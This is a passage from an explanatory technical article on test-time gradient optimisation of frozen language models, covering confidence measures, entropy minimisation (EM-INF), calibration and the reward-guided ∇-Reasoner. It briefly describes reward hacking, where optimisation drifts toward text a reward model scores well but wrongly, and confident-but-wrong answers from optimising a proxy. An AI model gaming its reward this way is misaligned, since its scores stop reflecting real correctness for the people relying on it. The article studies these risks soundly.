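# Gradient-based optimisation of a language model's logits and latent thoughts during generation, and the risk of optimising for the model's own confidence

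## Background: how a model generates text and how its confidence is measured

A large language model generates text one small piece at a time. Its output depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Test-time optimisation methods try to improve the answer to a single question after training has ended. In the methods covered here, the model is frozen, meaning its weights don't change. Instead, a procedure adjusts some temporary quantity in the computation in repeated small steps to increase some score. This quantity might be the raw scores the model gives to possible next words, or a few extra vectors placed among its inputs.

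Ideally, the score would measure correctness, but the correct answer isn't available while the model is generating. Several of these methods instead use the model's own confidence, computed from the probabilities it already assigns to words. Confidence then serves as a proxy objective, a measurable score that stands in for the real goal. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) states the premise that a reasonably capable model is more likely to be correct when it is confident. That premise can fail on a given question. *Thinking on the Fly* (Ye, Liang and Shan, 2025) describes a method that raises confidence by adjusting vectors, and reports cases where it made the model more confident in a wrong answer.

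### From text to probabilities

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words, drawn from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in that vocabulary. A program picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of one-step probabilities:

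P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · … · P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Nearly all current models are transformers, a design in which a stack of layers repeatedly transforms a list of vectors, one per token position. These internal vectors are the hidden states. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, lays out the last two steps. The final hidden state, h, compresses the whole context into one vector of about a thousand to ten thousand numbers. Every token v in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, and the inner product of that vector with h gives the token's logit, z(v), a raw score that can be any real number. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

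p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), summing over every token u in the vocabulary

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. A test-time method can change the logits directly, or it can change the hidden vectors from which the model computes them.

*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy case with three tokens, *a*, *b* and *c*, whose logits are 3, 2 and 0. Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit, here *a*. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it picks *a* about 70% of the time and *c* occasionally. Temperature is a number T that divides every logit before the softmax. At T = 0.5 the probabilities sharpen to about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002,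 and at T = 2 they flatten to about 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. Temperature never changes the ranking, and as T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

Many systems also restrict the draw. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) defines the two usual rules: top-k sampling keeps only the k likeliest tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability passes a threshold. (Top-k sampling is a rule for picking tokens. Top-k confidence, defined below, is a score, and the two share little besides the name.)

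Ji and colleagues point out that greedy decoding and sampling both solve the problem of choosing a distribution over tokens that maximises the expected logit plus λ times the distribution's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. Setting λ to the temperature gives the softmax probabilities, and setting it to zero gives greedy decoding. The objective for ordinary sampling therefore includes a term that favours spread, and a method that lowers entropy reverses the sign of that term.

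Training fits the model's probabilities to a large body of text, so a high probability means "typical, not correct", as Aboulalaâ stresses. The typical continuation is often correct, because most of the sums and capital cities people write down are right. But where a popular error appears more often than its correction, the error can be the more probable text.

### What a gradient step changes

Suppose a score depends on some adjustable numbers. The gradient lists, for each number, how fast the score would change if that number moved slightly. Gradient descent lowers a score by moving every number a little way against the gradient:

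new value = old value − η × gradient

Gradient ascent uses a plus sign and raises the score. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Backpropagation computes all the derivatives together by applying the chain rule backwards through the network. A method that cannot or does not differentiate its score can use a policy gradient, which estimates the uphill direction by trying random variations and comparing their rewards.

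A two-token example shows how lowering entropy changes the probabilities. Token A's logit is 1 higher than token B's, so A has probability 0.73. The gap between the logits is the only number being adjusted. Widening it lowers the entropy at a rate equal to the gap times the two probabilities, which is 1 × 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.20. One gradient step with η = 1 therefore widens the gap to 1.20 and raises A's probability to 0.77. If B had been ahead by the same margin, the step would have raised B's probability by the same amount, because the calculation doesn't use any information about which token leads to the right answer.

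Training adjusts the model's weights, using a small batch of examples at each step, and the resulting model is used for every later question. With a frozen model, the adjustable numbers belong to one question, or to one token of one answer. Agarwal and colleagues tried both ways of lowering entropy. Two of their methods update the weights, while a third adjusts only the logits at each decoding step. Ye and colleagues adjust between two and ten "latent thought" vectors, which are continuous vectors that sit among the model's inputs but are not text, and they build a fresh set for each problem.

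A bad change to the weights can damage later answers too, whereas a bad temporary vector affects only one. But a weight update has to suit many questions at once, which limits how closely it can fit the quirks of any single question. A vector tuned for one question has no such constraint, so in principle it can fit that question's score very closely, even where a high score does not mean the answer is correct.

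Researchers used gradients to steer frozen models before they became interested in confidence. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) steered GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by taking 3 to 10 gradient steps per token on its stored activations. The aim was to raise the text's score on a small separate model of some attribute, such as a positive tone or a scientific topic. Without a constraint, the updates soon led to unrealistic text that the attribute model wrongly scored highly, so the researchers added a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the steered output and the original model's. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another.

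### Four measures of confidence

An intrinsic confidence signal is a score computed from the model's output probabilities alone, with no outside check of the answer. It differs from a self-reward, where the model is prompted to judge its own answer and the verdict becomes the score. Four intrinsic signals matter most as objectives. All logarithms below are natural.

**Token entropy** is the standard measure of spread at one position:

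H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, summing over the vocabulary

Token entropy is zero when one token holds all the probability, and it reaches log V when all V tokens are equally likely, about 11.5 for a vocabulary of a hundred thousand. The three-token example above has an entropy of 0.71 at temperature 1 and 0.38 at temperature 0.5. Minimising token entropy rewards a concentrated distribution at every step, regardless of which token is favoured. Agarwal and colleagues recommend this objective for long chains of reasoning, arguing that more deterministic steps keep the model from getting lost.

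**Sequence log-probability** looks only at the tokens that the model generated:

log P(y) = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂) + … + log p(yₙ)

The sum of the tokens' log-probabilities rewards a text that the model finds probable as a whole. Several different texts can each score well, so this objective puts less pressure on the model to narrow its choices at each step. Agarwal and colleagues use it to estimate entropy over whole texts ("trajectory-level" entropy), and suggest it for shorter problems where a few plausible solutions are worth trying. The sum favours shorter texts, because each further token adds a negative number or, at best, zero. Ten tokens at probability 0.9 total −1.05, and a hundred total −10.5. Dividing by the length removes this particular effect. Agarwal and colleagues define the reward without this division, but *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and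 colleagues, 2026) lists the same trajectory-level reward with it.

**Self-certainty** comes from Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*. It measures how far the model's distribution departs from the uniform distribution U, in which every token is equally likely:

KL(U ‖ p) = −(1/V) Σ log(V · pⱼ), summing over the vocabulary

The score for a text is the average over its positions. A flat distribution scores zero. Every token in the vocabulary has the same weight, 1/V, so the thousands of implausible tokens dominate the sum, and the score rises as their tiny probabilities shrink further.

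Entropy is closely related to self-certainty. Negative entropy equals KL(p ‖ U) minus log V, which is the same divergence taken in the other direction and shifted by a constant. He and colleagues call the two objectives functionally similar, and both reward peaked distributions. But as a distribution approaches the extreme, self-certainty can grow without limit, while entropy cannot fall below zero and unlikely tokens contribute almost nothing to it.

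**Top-k confidence** restricts the same kind of average to the k likeliest tokens:

C = −(1/k) Σ log pⱼ, summing over the k likeliest tokens

*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the top-k score to filter reasoning traces. Ye and colleagues use it as the reward for adjusting their vectors, with k between 5 and 20 and mostly 10. If k grows to the vocabulary size V, the formula becomes self-certainty plus the constant log V. This may be why Fu and colleagues also call the top-k score averaged over a text "self-certainty". The term can mean either formula, so it helps to check which one a paper uses.

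A high score indicates confidence, even though a negative log-probability normally measures surprise. Mallappa (2026) explains why in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* When nearly all the probability sits on the top candidate, the other candidates have tiny probabilities, so their negative log-probabilities are large and raise the average. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the same score as the negative logarithm of the geometric mean of the top k probabilities, which also shows that a single very small probability can dominate it.

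With k = 2 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the negative logarithms are 0.105 and 2.303, and their average is 1.20. The table adds three more pairs, the score for k = 1, and the entropy.

| Leading token | Runner-up | Top-k score, k = 2 | Top-k score, k = 1 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.31 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
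| 0.999 | 0.001 | 3.45 | 0.001 | 0.008 |

The k = 2 score rises by 0.51 between the first two rows, where the leading token gains 0.4 in probability, and by 1.15 between the last two, where that token gains only 0.009. Each further tenfold cut in the runner-up's probability adds another 1.15, so the score can grow without limit even though the leading token's probability can barely rise further. With k = 1, the runner-up drops out of the formula and the score falls as the distribution sharpens, so maximising it would spread the probability out.

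The slopes also differ, which matters for gradient-based optimisation. In the two-token case, widening the logit gap raises the k = 2 score at a rate equal to the leading probability minus one half, which approaches 0.5 as the gap grows. The corresponding slope for entropy has shrunk to about 0.007 by the last row. An entropy objective therefore provides almost no gradient once the model is nearly certain, while a top-k objective continues to widen the gap.

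The score can also be high when the model is very uncertain. If a hundred tokens are equally likely, at 0.01 each, the k = 2 score is 4.61, higher than anything in the table. The score indicates confidence only where the top k tokens hold most of the probability, so the 2026 paper on faithful confidence limits its interpretation of the score to "the regime targeted by DeepConf", the filtering method of Fu and colleagues. Differentiating the formula shows that raising the leading token's logit raises the score only if that token's probability already exceeds 1/k, which is 0.1 for k = 10 and 0.5 for k = 2. Below that threshold, gradient ascent on the score pushes the model towards a flatter distribution.

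### What the measures track before anyone optimises them

Most evidence that these scores correlate with correctness comes from text that models generated in the ordinary way. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026), the average correlation with accuracy was 0.605 for self-certainty, 0.571 for negative entropy, 0.527 for average log-probability and 0.219 for negative perplexity, which is a rescaled average log-probability. The correlation was 0.594 for the negative of the token count, which involves no probabilities.

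Mallappa tested whether confidence carries information about correctness beyond the length of the reasoning chain. The study sampled 16 chains for each of 500 mathematics problems from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and scored each chain by the lowest 2,048-token average of its top-20 confidence, as Fu and colleagues do. On the competition problems, a correct chain outscored an incorrect chain for the same problem 58.5% of the time. Choosing the shorter chain picked the correct one 71.5% of the time. After a correction for length, both the confidence score and plain average confidence performed at chance on both of the study's benchmarks. The study used one small model, and only 127 of the problems had both correct and incorrect chains to compare, so it does not establish that confidence never carries information beyond length. It does show that confidence can correlate with correctness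 for reasons other than the model's grasp of the problem.

Fu and colleagues still found the score useful in practice. They drew 512 reasoning traces per problem from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, kept the 10% with the highest confidence near the end, and took a confidence-weighted vote on their answers. Compared with a plain majority vote, this raised accuracy from 97.0% to 99.9% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition but lowered it from 92.9% to 88.9% on another competition, HMMT 2025. They warn that a vote among very few traces goes wrong if the model is biased towards a particular error. Kang and colleagues likewise found that some samples have spuriously high self-certainty, and that choosing the single most self-certain answer did worse than a majority vote on mathematics problems with clear final answers.

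These methods all use the score to select among texts that the model generates as usual. *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation*, a 2026 paper on choosing single reasoning steps, applies selection during generation by sampling several candidates for the next step and keeping the most self-certain, but the candidates still come from the unaltered model. Gradient-based optimisation instead searches for logits or vectors that make the score high, and it can reach states that ordinary generation would rarely or never produce. A correlation observed across ordinary outputs is weak evidence that the same correlation holds for those states.

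### Accuracy, calibration and stability

People who call a model "reliable" may mean that it is usually right, that its confidence matches how often it is right, or that it behaves the same way when run again. The first property is accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. A test-time method can improve one of the three properties while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse.

The second is calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with a simple expectation: of 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. To measure the departure from this ideal they sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

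ECE = Σ (share of predictions in bin m) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence is 0.9 and it gets 45 right, so its accuracy is 0.75 and the gap is 0.15. On the other 40 its confidence is 0.6 and it gets 26 right, so its accuracy is 0.65 and the gap is 0.05. Weighting each gap by its share of the questions gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. Overall accuracy is 0.71. If some procedure then raises the confidence of every answer to 0.99 without changing any answers, accuracy stays at 0.71 but the ECE rises to 0.99 − 0.71 = 0.28.

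A low ECE does not by itself make confidence useful. If the same model gave every answer a confidence of exactly 0.71, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence could not be used to tell good answers from bad ones. The ability to tell them apart using confidence is called discrimination.

Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of their day, mostly image classifiers, were systematically overconfident. Part of their explanation is that once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number T that they fit on labelled examples held back from training. For one network on an image dataset, this cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Dividing by T never changes which class scores highest, so accuracy did not change. But *Revisiting the Calibration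 of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some later families of image classifiers are both accurate and well calibrated.

Optimising for confidence lowers entropy, which affects the logits much as lowering the temperature does. Guo and colleagues used labels to determine whether to raise or lower the temperature, and by how much, whereas a procedure that only maximises confidence in effect always lowers it. This would harm only calibration in a classifier, but when a language model samples its answer token by token, a sharper distribution at one step can change the next token and, through it, the rest of the answer.

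Calibration also takes some care to define for these models. ECE requires a confidence between 0 and 1 for each complete answer, but the measures above score individual tokens, some on scales with no upper limit. A top-k score of 3.45, for example, is not a probability. The paper on faithful confidence converts the scores using a normalising constant of 8, chosen from the range of scores in its preliminary experiments. This is workable, but any calibration figure based on such a conversion depends partly on the constant.

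The third sense of reliability is stability across runs and settings. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows a scheme from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering that separates consistency (the same behaviour on repeated runs), robustness (steady performance when conditions change), predictability (which includes calibration) and safety (limits on the harm a failure does). It treats all four as independent of accuracy. Stability combines the first two. One of the paper's consistency scores is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs in which the system succeeds at a given task. The score is 0 when half the runs succeed and 1 when all succeed or all fail, so a system that always fails a task still counts as fully consistent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent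 gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

Stability matters more for test-time optimisation because the method adds its own settings: the learning rate, the number of steps, the number of vectors and the value of k. Ye and colleagues tuned these separately for each benchmark, then repeated the tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with one fixed configuration. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 48.66% with tuning, 46.83% with the fixed configuration and 42.35% with ordinary step-by-step prompting, so by that test most of the gain did not depend on the tuning. Variation between runs is harder to judge, because the procedure perturbs the vectors with random noise and they used a single random seed throughout.

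## Methods that optimise the logits

Logits are the easiest quantity to adjust during generation because they come at the end of the model's computation. A program can change them without touching the earlier layers, and the softmax formula gives the exact effect on the next token's probabilities. EM-INF, the frozen-model method from Agarwal and colleagues, adjusts the logits of one token at a time and uses only the model's own entropy as its score. The method in *∇-Reasoner* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) drafts a whole continuation, adjusts the logits at every position, and scores the result with a separate reward model.

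### EM-INF: lowering entropy one token at a time

At each position the frozen model computes its logits as usual. EM-INF then treats that list of numbers, one per vocabulary entry, as the thing to optimise:

1. Compute the probabilities from the logits, and the entropy H from the probabilities.
2. If H is above a threshold δ, change the logits by one gradient step that lowers H.
3. Repeat. Agarwal and colleagues found that 5 to 15 steps are enough.
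4. Sample a token from the adjusted distribution, append it to the text, and run the model again to get fresh logits for the next position.

The adjusted logits then disappear, and only the sampled token carries over to the next position. The loss for each position is

L = max(H, δ)

Once the entropy falls below δ, the loss is constant, its gradient is zero, and the logits stop changing. Agarwal and colleagues added the threshold because unlimited optimisation would turn the method into greedy decoding, and they got the best results with δ between 0.1 and 0.5. With two candidate tokens, an entropy of 0.5 corresponds to an 80/20 split and an entropy of 0.1 to a 98/2 split. EM-INF therefore acts only at the uncertain positions in an answer, where the entropy starts above δ.

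The procedure takes little compute because it does not backpropagate through the model. Each step handles only about 150,000 numbers for the Qwen2.5 models in the experiments, while one of the smaller models has 7 billion weights. The model runs once per token, as in ordinary decoding, whereas sampling N answers and taking a vote needs N times as many runs.

### The entropy gradient

Because the probabilities must sum to one, raising one logit lowers every other token's probability. For the softmax, the derivative of pⱼ with respect to zᵢ is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) when j = i and −pᵢpⱼ otherwise. Suppose a score depends on the probabilities, and let sⱼ be its slope with respect to pⱼ. The chain rule then gives

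∂(score)/∂zᵢ = pᵢ × (sᵢ − Σ pⱼsⱼ)

Gradient ascent raises a token's logit if its slope is above the probability-weighted average, and the size of the change is proportional to the token's probability.

Lowering entropy means raising −H = Σ pⱼ log pⱼ. Its slope is sᵢ = log pᵢ + 1, and the average slope is −H + 1. Subtracting the two gives the update for EM-INF:

zᵢ → zᵢ + η pᵢ (log pᵢ + H)

Take three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for which H is 1.03. With η = 1, one step does the following:

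| Token | Probability | log p + H | Move in logit | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | +0.337 | +0.168 | 0.561 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.174 | −0.052 | 0.270 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.580 | −0.116 | 0.169 |

The changes to the logits sum to zero, and the entropy H falls from 1.03 to 0.98. A token's logit rises only if its probability exceeds e^(−H), which is 0.357 at the starting entropy.

*What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) gives a more general rule, which it credits to Cui and colleagues (2025). For any small change to the logits, the change in entropy is approximately the negative of the covariance between the tokens' log-probabilities and the changes to their logits. For the moves in the table, the rule predicts a fall of 0.044, close to the actual fall of 0.052. The rule implies that any adjustment that tends to favour already likely tokens will lower entropy,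 whatever its purpose.

In *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, Ma, Li and Xiang (2025) reach the same gradient with respect to the logits by splitting entropy into two parts, though they work mainly with image classifiers and weight updates. Minimising one part raises the logits of likely classes, and minimising the other lowers every logit in proportion to its class's probability. They point out that the gradient vanishes both near certainty and when all classes are equally likely. The entropy gradient therefore gives EM-INF no direction when all tokens are equally likely.

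### Why the leading token keeps its lead

In the table, A started ahead and pulled further ahead. With these steps, the leading token's lead can never shrink. H is the average of −log p over the tokens, weighted by probability, and the leading token has the smallest −log p, so its log p + H cannot be negative and its logit never falls. If another token's log p + H is negative, that token's logit falls. If it is positive, the logit rises, but by no more than the leading token's, because the two factors that are multiplied to give the step, p and log p + H, are both no larger than the leading token's. Agarwal and colleagues prove the same result. It holds for plain gradient steps of any size, but not necessarily for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each logit separately.

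Greedy decoding therefore picks the same token with or without EM-INF. The next position then starts from the same text and the same logits, so the whole answer comes out the same. Agarwal and colleagues therefore sample from the adjusted distribution, and any gain has to come from sampling lower-ranked tokens less often. This helps when the leading token is the right one. If B were the right token in the table, the step would have cut the chance of picking it from 0.30 to 0.27, and further steps would lower it more.

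The room for improvement also depends on how random the sampling was. Agarwal and colleagues sample at a temperature of 0.1 unless they state otherwise. At that temperature, A's probability would already be above 0.99 without any optimisation, so ordinary sampling differs from greedy decoding mainly when the top tokens are nearly tied. Without its threshold, EM-INF becomes greedy decoding, so greedy decoding is the natural control.

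Less randomness is a drawback when a system samples several answers and takes a majority vote, because voting works best when the answers differ. Agarwal and colleagues combined EM-INF with voting and found that the benefit shrank as the number of samples grew.

### How this differs from lowering the temperature

Lowering the temperature slightly moves each logit in proportion to log p + H, apart from a constant shift that has no effect on the probabilities. The entropy gradient is the same expression multiplied by p, which matters most for rare tokens. For a token with probability 0.00001 in a distribution whose entropy is 1.03, log p + H is about −10.5, so a lower temperature suppresses it more strongly than any token in the table. The entropy gradient moves its logit by only about −0.0001. EM-INF therefore mostly separates the leading candidates from one another and barely changes the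 logits of unlikely tokens.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested "adaptive temperature", to separate the effect of low entropy from the effect of this way of lowering it. At each position, the method searches for the highest temperature that brings the entropy down to a target. The target is the larger of δ and a fixed fraction of the original entropy. Fractions between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best.

Agarwal and colleagues also note that logit optimisation, unlike a change of temperature, can reorder the tokens below the top one. They suggest that this is probably why EM-INF outscored adaptive temperature on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming problems. But their proof that reordering can happen allows an arbitrarily large step size. Differentiating the update shows that a plain gradient step preserves the entire ranking unless η exceeds e^(H+2). This threshold is never below about 7.4,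 and it is about 21 for the distribution in the table. It also rises with entropy, so reordering requires the largest steps at uncertain positions, which is where they expect it to happen. Any reordering must therefore come from very large steps or from the optimiser's rescaling, rather than from the entropy objective itself.

### Low entropy at one step and over a whole text

EM-INF lowers the entropy of the next token, which is not the same as lowering the entropy of the whole answer. *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact gradient for the whole answer, which has two terms. One lowers the entropy at each position of the sampled text. The other is a policy gradient, which accounts for how an update changes which texts the model is likely to produce. The derivation is for weight updates and was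 tested on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, but a small example shows that the same issue arises with logits.

Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4. The rest of the answer has an entropy of 2.0 after A and zero after B. The entropy of the whole answer is the entropy of the first choice, 0.67, plus 0.6 × 2.0, which makes 1.87. Minimising the entropy of the first choice raises A's probability. If that probability reaches 1, the first choice has no entropy, but the entropy of the whole answer has risen to 2.0. EM-INF then lowers the entropy of the later positions, but by that point the text already contains A.

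### ∇-Reasoner: revising a draft with a reward model

∇-Reasoner looks ahead before choosing each token. It requires a reward model, a separately trained network that reads a question and an answer and outputs a number intended to reflect the answer's quality. Wang and colleagues used existing reward models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The procedure at each position is:

1. Starting from the prompt and the tokens accepted so far, the language model writes a complete continuation. The program stores the logits at every position.
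2. Gradient descent adjusts all of these logits together to lower the loss given below.
3. The program resamples only the first token of the continuation, using its adjusted logits.
4. If the token is the same as before, the program accepts it. If it is different, the language model writes a new continuation from it, and the reward model scores both complete answers. The program keeps the new token only if its answer scores higher.
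5. The accepted token joins the prompt, and the procedure moves on to the next position.

For a continuation y of a prompt x, the loss is

L(y) = −log π(y | x) − λ r(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability the frozen model assigns to the continuation, r is the reward, and λ sets the weight of the reward relative to the likelihood.

Gradient descent needs inputs that vary smoothly, but tokens are discrete, and no token lies halfway between "plus" and "times". A transformer receives each token as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Wang and colleagues use a standard approximation called the straight-through estimator. To compute the loss, the program gives the language model and the reward model the one-hot vector of the token with the highest logit at each position, so both receive ordinary text. To compute the gradient, it treats the input as the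 softmax probabilities, which vary smoothly with the logits. The resulting gradient estimates which token substitutions would lower the loss. The actual loss stays constant until a different token has the highest logit at some position, which changes the text. The program therefore reuses the part of the gradient that takes the most computation until the text changes, which saved 63.8% of the model calls needed for gradients. Because both models receive the same one-hot vectors, they must share a vocabulary.

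The softmax formula from the entropy derivation also applies here, with the slope sᵢ now being the estimated benefit of placing token i at a given position. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the estimated benefit is 1 for B and 0 for A and C. The probability-weighted average benefit is 0.3, so with η = 1 and a temperature of 1, the logits of A, B and C change by −0.15, +0.21 and −0.06. Two such steps make B the most probable token. EM-INF cannot move a less probable token into first place this way, because its slopes depend only on the probabilities.

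Wang and colleagues used much gentler settings in their experiments. They ran 20 steps of AdamW, a variant of Adam, with a learning rate that started at 0.01 and declined. AdamW typically moves each number by at most about the learning rate per step, so over 20 steps a logit would move by at most about 0.2, and the gap between two logits would change by at most about 0.4. A token could therefore overtake the most likely token only if it started with at least about two-thirds of that token's probability. The resampling in step 3 can also pick a token that has not become the most likely, and step 4 then keeps or rejects it by comparing rewards.

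### The rejection step and its costs

The comparison in step 4 guards against bad gradient estimates, because a token that looked promising must still produce a higher-scoring complete answer. In the faster version that Wang and colleagues used in their experiments, the program carries the current draft from position to position and replaces it only with a higher-scoring one, so the final answer cannot score lower than the first draft. Keeping the higher-scoring draft is also a form of best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Some of the method's benefit could come from this selection rather than from the gradients.

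Wang and colleagues measured how often the program rejected a new candidate. In best-of-N sampling, the k-th independent answer beats all the earlier ones with probability 1/k, so with eight answers the expected rejection rate is 66.0%. Their measurements without gradient optimisation were within a percentage point of that. With ∇-Reasoner the rate was 32.8% for the Qwen2.5 base model, 28.9% for its instruction-tuned version and 40.1% for a Llama model. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the gradient steps. But best-of-N writes each answer from the beginning, while ∇-Reasoner usually rewrites only from a point partway through an answer that already scores well, which should raise the acceptance rate even if the changes were random. The rates also measure success by the reward model's score, not by whether the answer is correct.

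Running the optimisation at every position would be very slow, so the program runs it only where the entropy exceeds 0.25 and the gradient is large, which skips 89.2% of the optimisation steps. After eight drafts in total, it keeps the rest of the current draft. With two candidates, an entropy of 0.25 corresponds to a split of about 93/7. Wherever the model is more certain than that, the program accepts the drafted token without optimising it. A confident mistake therefore remains unless a revision earlier in the text leads the model to write something else.

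Even so, the method does far more arithmetic than sampling. In an idealised timing test on 83 competition problems, it performed about 26 times as many operations as best-of-8 but took only slightly longer, at 152 seconds compared with 136. This is because a graphics processor can handle all the positions of a finished draft in parallel but has to generate new tokens one after another.

### How later tokens change earlier ones

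A token in the middle of the draft affects the loss in three ways, so Wang and colleagues split its gradient into three parts. The first part favours tokens that are likely given the preceding text. The second favours tokens that make the rest of the draft more probable, because the attention layers let each position use information from earlier ones. The third favours tokens that would raise the reward model's score for the full answer. In ordinary decoding, the model picks each token before any later ones exist, so only the preceding text can influence the choice. Wang and colleagues note that earlier work on steering text with gradients often left out the second part too.

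The ∇-Reasoner paper illustrates this with a simplified arithmetic problem. Someone buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs that increase its value by 150%. With greedy decoding, the model multiplies 80,000 by 1.5, gets a new value of $120,000, and answers that the owner lost $10,000. ∇-Reasoner first changes the multiplication sign to a plus sign, so the calculation begins "80,000 +". The model continues with 80,000 × 1.5 but still gives the total as 120,000, ignoring the first term. ∇-Reasoner then replaces "120" with "200", and the model reaches the correct profit of $70,000.

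The second part of the gradient can also work against a correction. The model wrote the rest of the draft to follow the original token, so those later words tend to be more probable after that token than after a replacement. Until the draft changes, the likelihood term tends to favour the original mistake, and the reward term has to outweigh it. It is therefore sensible to keep only the first token of the optimised draft and have the model write a new continuation, rather than use the whole draft as the answer.

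### The claimed equivalence with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually improves a language model by changing its weights so that its answers earn higher rewards. To keep the model from drifting too far, many systems subtract a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the new model's distribution and the original's. The ideal result of this training has a known form. It gives each answer a probability proportional to

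π(y) × exp(λ r(y))

which is the original probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. This expression equals exp(−L(y)), where L is ∇-Reasoner's loss.

Wang and colleagues' theorem builds on this connection. Suppose an answer sampled from the original model moves continuously downhill on L, with random noise of a specific strength added along the way. After infinite time, the answer's distribution matches that of the ideally trained model, although the weights never change.

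The theorem assumes that both networks can process points between the discrete tokens, that noise is present throughout, and that the process runs until it converges. Wang and colleagues' implementation of ∇-Reasoner meets none of these conditions. The networks read one-hot tokens, and the optimisation adds no noise to the gradient steps and stops after 20 of them. Removing the noise is enough to change what the method would converge to. Suppose the model gives one answer a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, with rewards of 0 and 1, and λ is 2. The ideally trained model would give the second answer with probability 0.65 and the first with probability 0.35. A noiseless search that found the lowest loss would return the second answer every time. The theorem explains why this loss is a reasonable choice, but it doesn't guarantee that the algorithm matches a trained model. It also takes the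 reward as given, so any errors in the reward model would carry over even if every assumption held.

### What each method can inflate

EM-INF computes its score from the same logits it adjusts, so it can reduce entropy just by widening the gaps between them, without any new evidence about the answer.

∇-Reasoner's likelihood term, log π(y | x), is the sequence log-probability, which is also an intrinsic confidence signal. If λ were zero, the method would optimise confidence alone by searching for text to which the model assigns a higher probability. But the frozen model recomputes this probability from the tokens in the draft, so the score can rise only if the text changes, and scaling up the stored logits alone has no effect.

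The reward model adds information that EM-INF lacks, and the likelihood term limits how far the method can optimise for the reward. Wang and colleagues include this term because maximising the reward alone could lead to reward hacking, where the text drifts away from answers that the reward model can score reliably. The likelihood term affects which answer the method favours, whereas EM-INF's threshold limits only how far the distribution sharpens. It can also count against a correct answer if the language model assigns that answer a low probability. An answer with a probability of 0.2 has a lower loss than one with a probability of 0.8 only if its advantage in reward, multiplied by λ, exceeds log 4, or about 1.39.

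## Methods that optimise hidden vectors

EM-INF adjusts the logits, so it can't change which token scores highest. Other methods adjust vectors earlier in the computation, which can change the answer even under greedy decoding. *SLOT* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and LatentSeek, from *Seek in the Dark* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), adjust vectors at the last hidden layer, just before the logits. *GradCuit* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does so at a middle layer. *Model Whisper* (Kang, Shi and Chen, 2026), with its Test-Time Steering Vectors, and Latent Thought Policy Optimization (LTPO), from Ye and colleagues, do so at the input.

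| Method | Where the vectors sit | Score to raise | Source of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLOT | Last hidden layer, one vector for all positions | Likelihood of the prompt's own text | Backpropagation through the output layer |
| LatentSeek | Last hidden layer, one vector per early token | The model's verdict on its answer | Policy gradient, each vector from its own token |
| GradCuit | Middle layer, between prompt and answer | The model's verdict on its answer | Policy gradient, each vector from every answer token |
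| Test-Time Steering Vectors | Input, before the prompt | Low entropy in the answer | Backpropagation through the whole model |
| LTPO | Input, after the prompt | Top-k confidence at the vectors' own positions | An estimate from random noise |

Only the last two use an intrinsic confidence signal. The first three show other ways a program can use the same kind of vector.

### Why an earlier vector can change the answer

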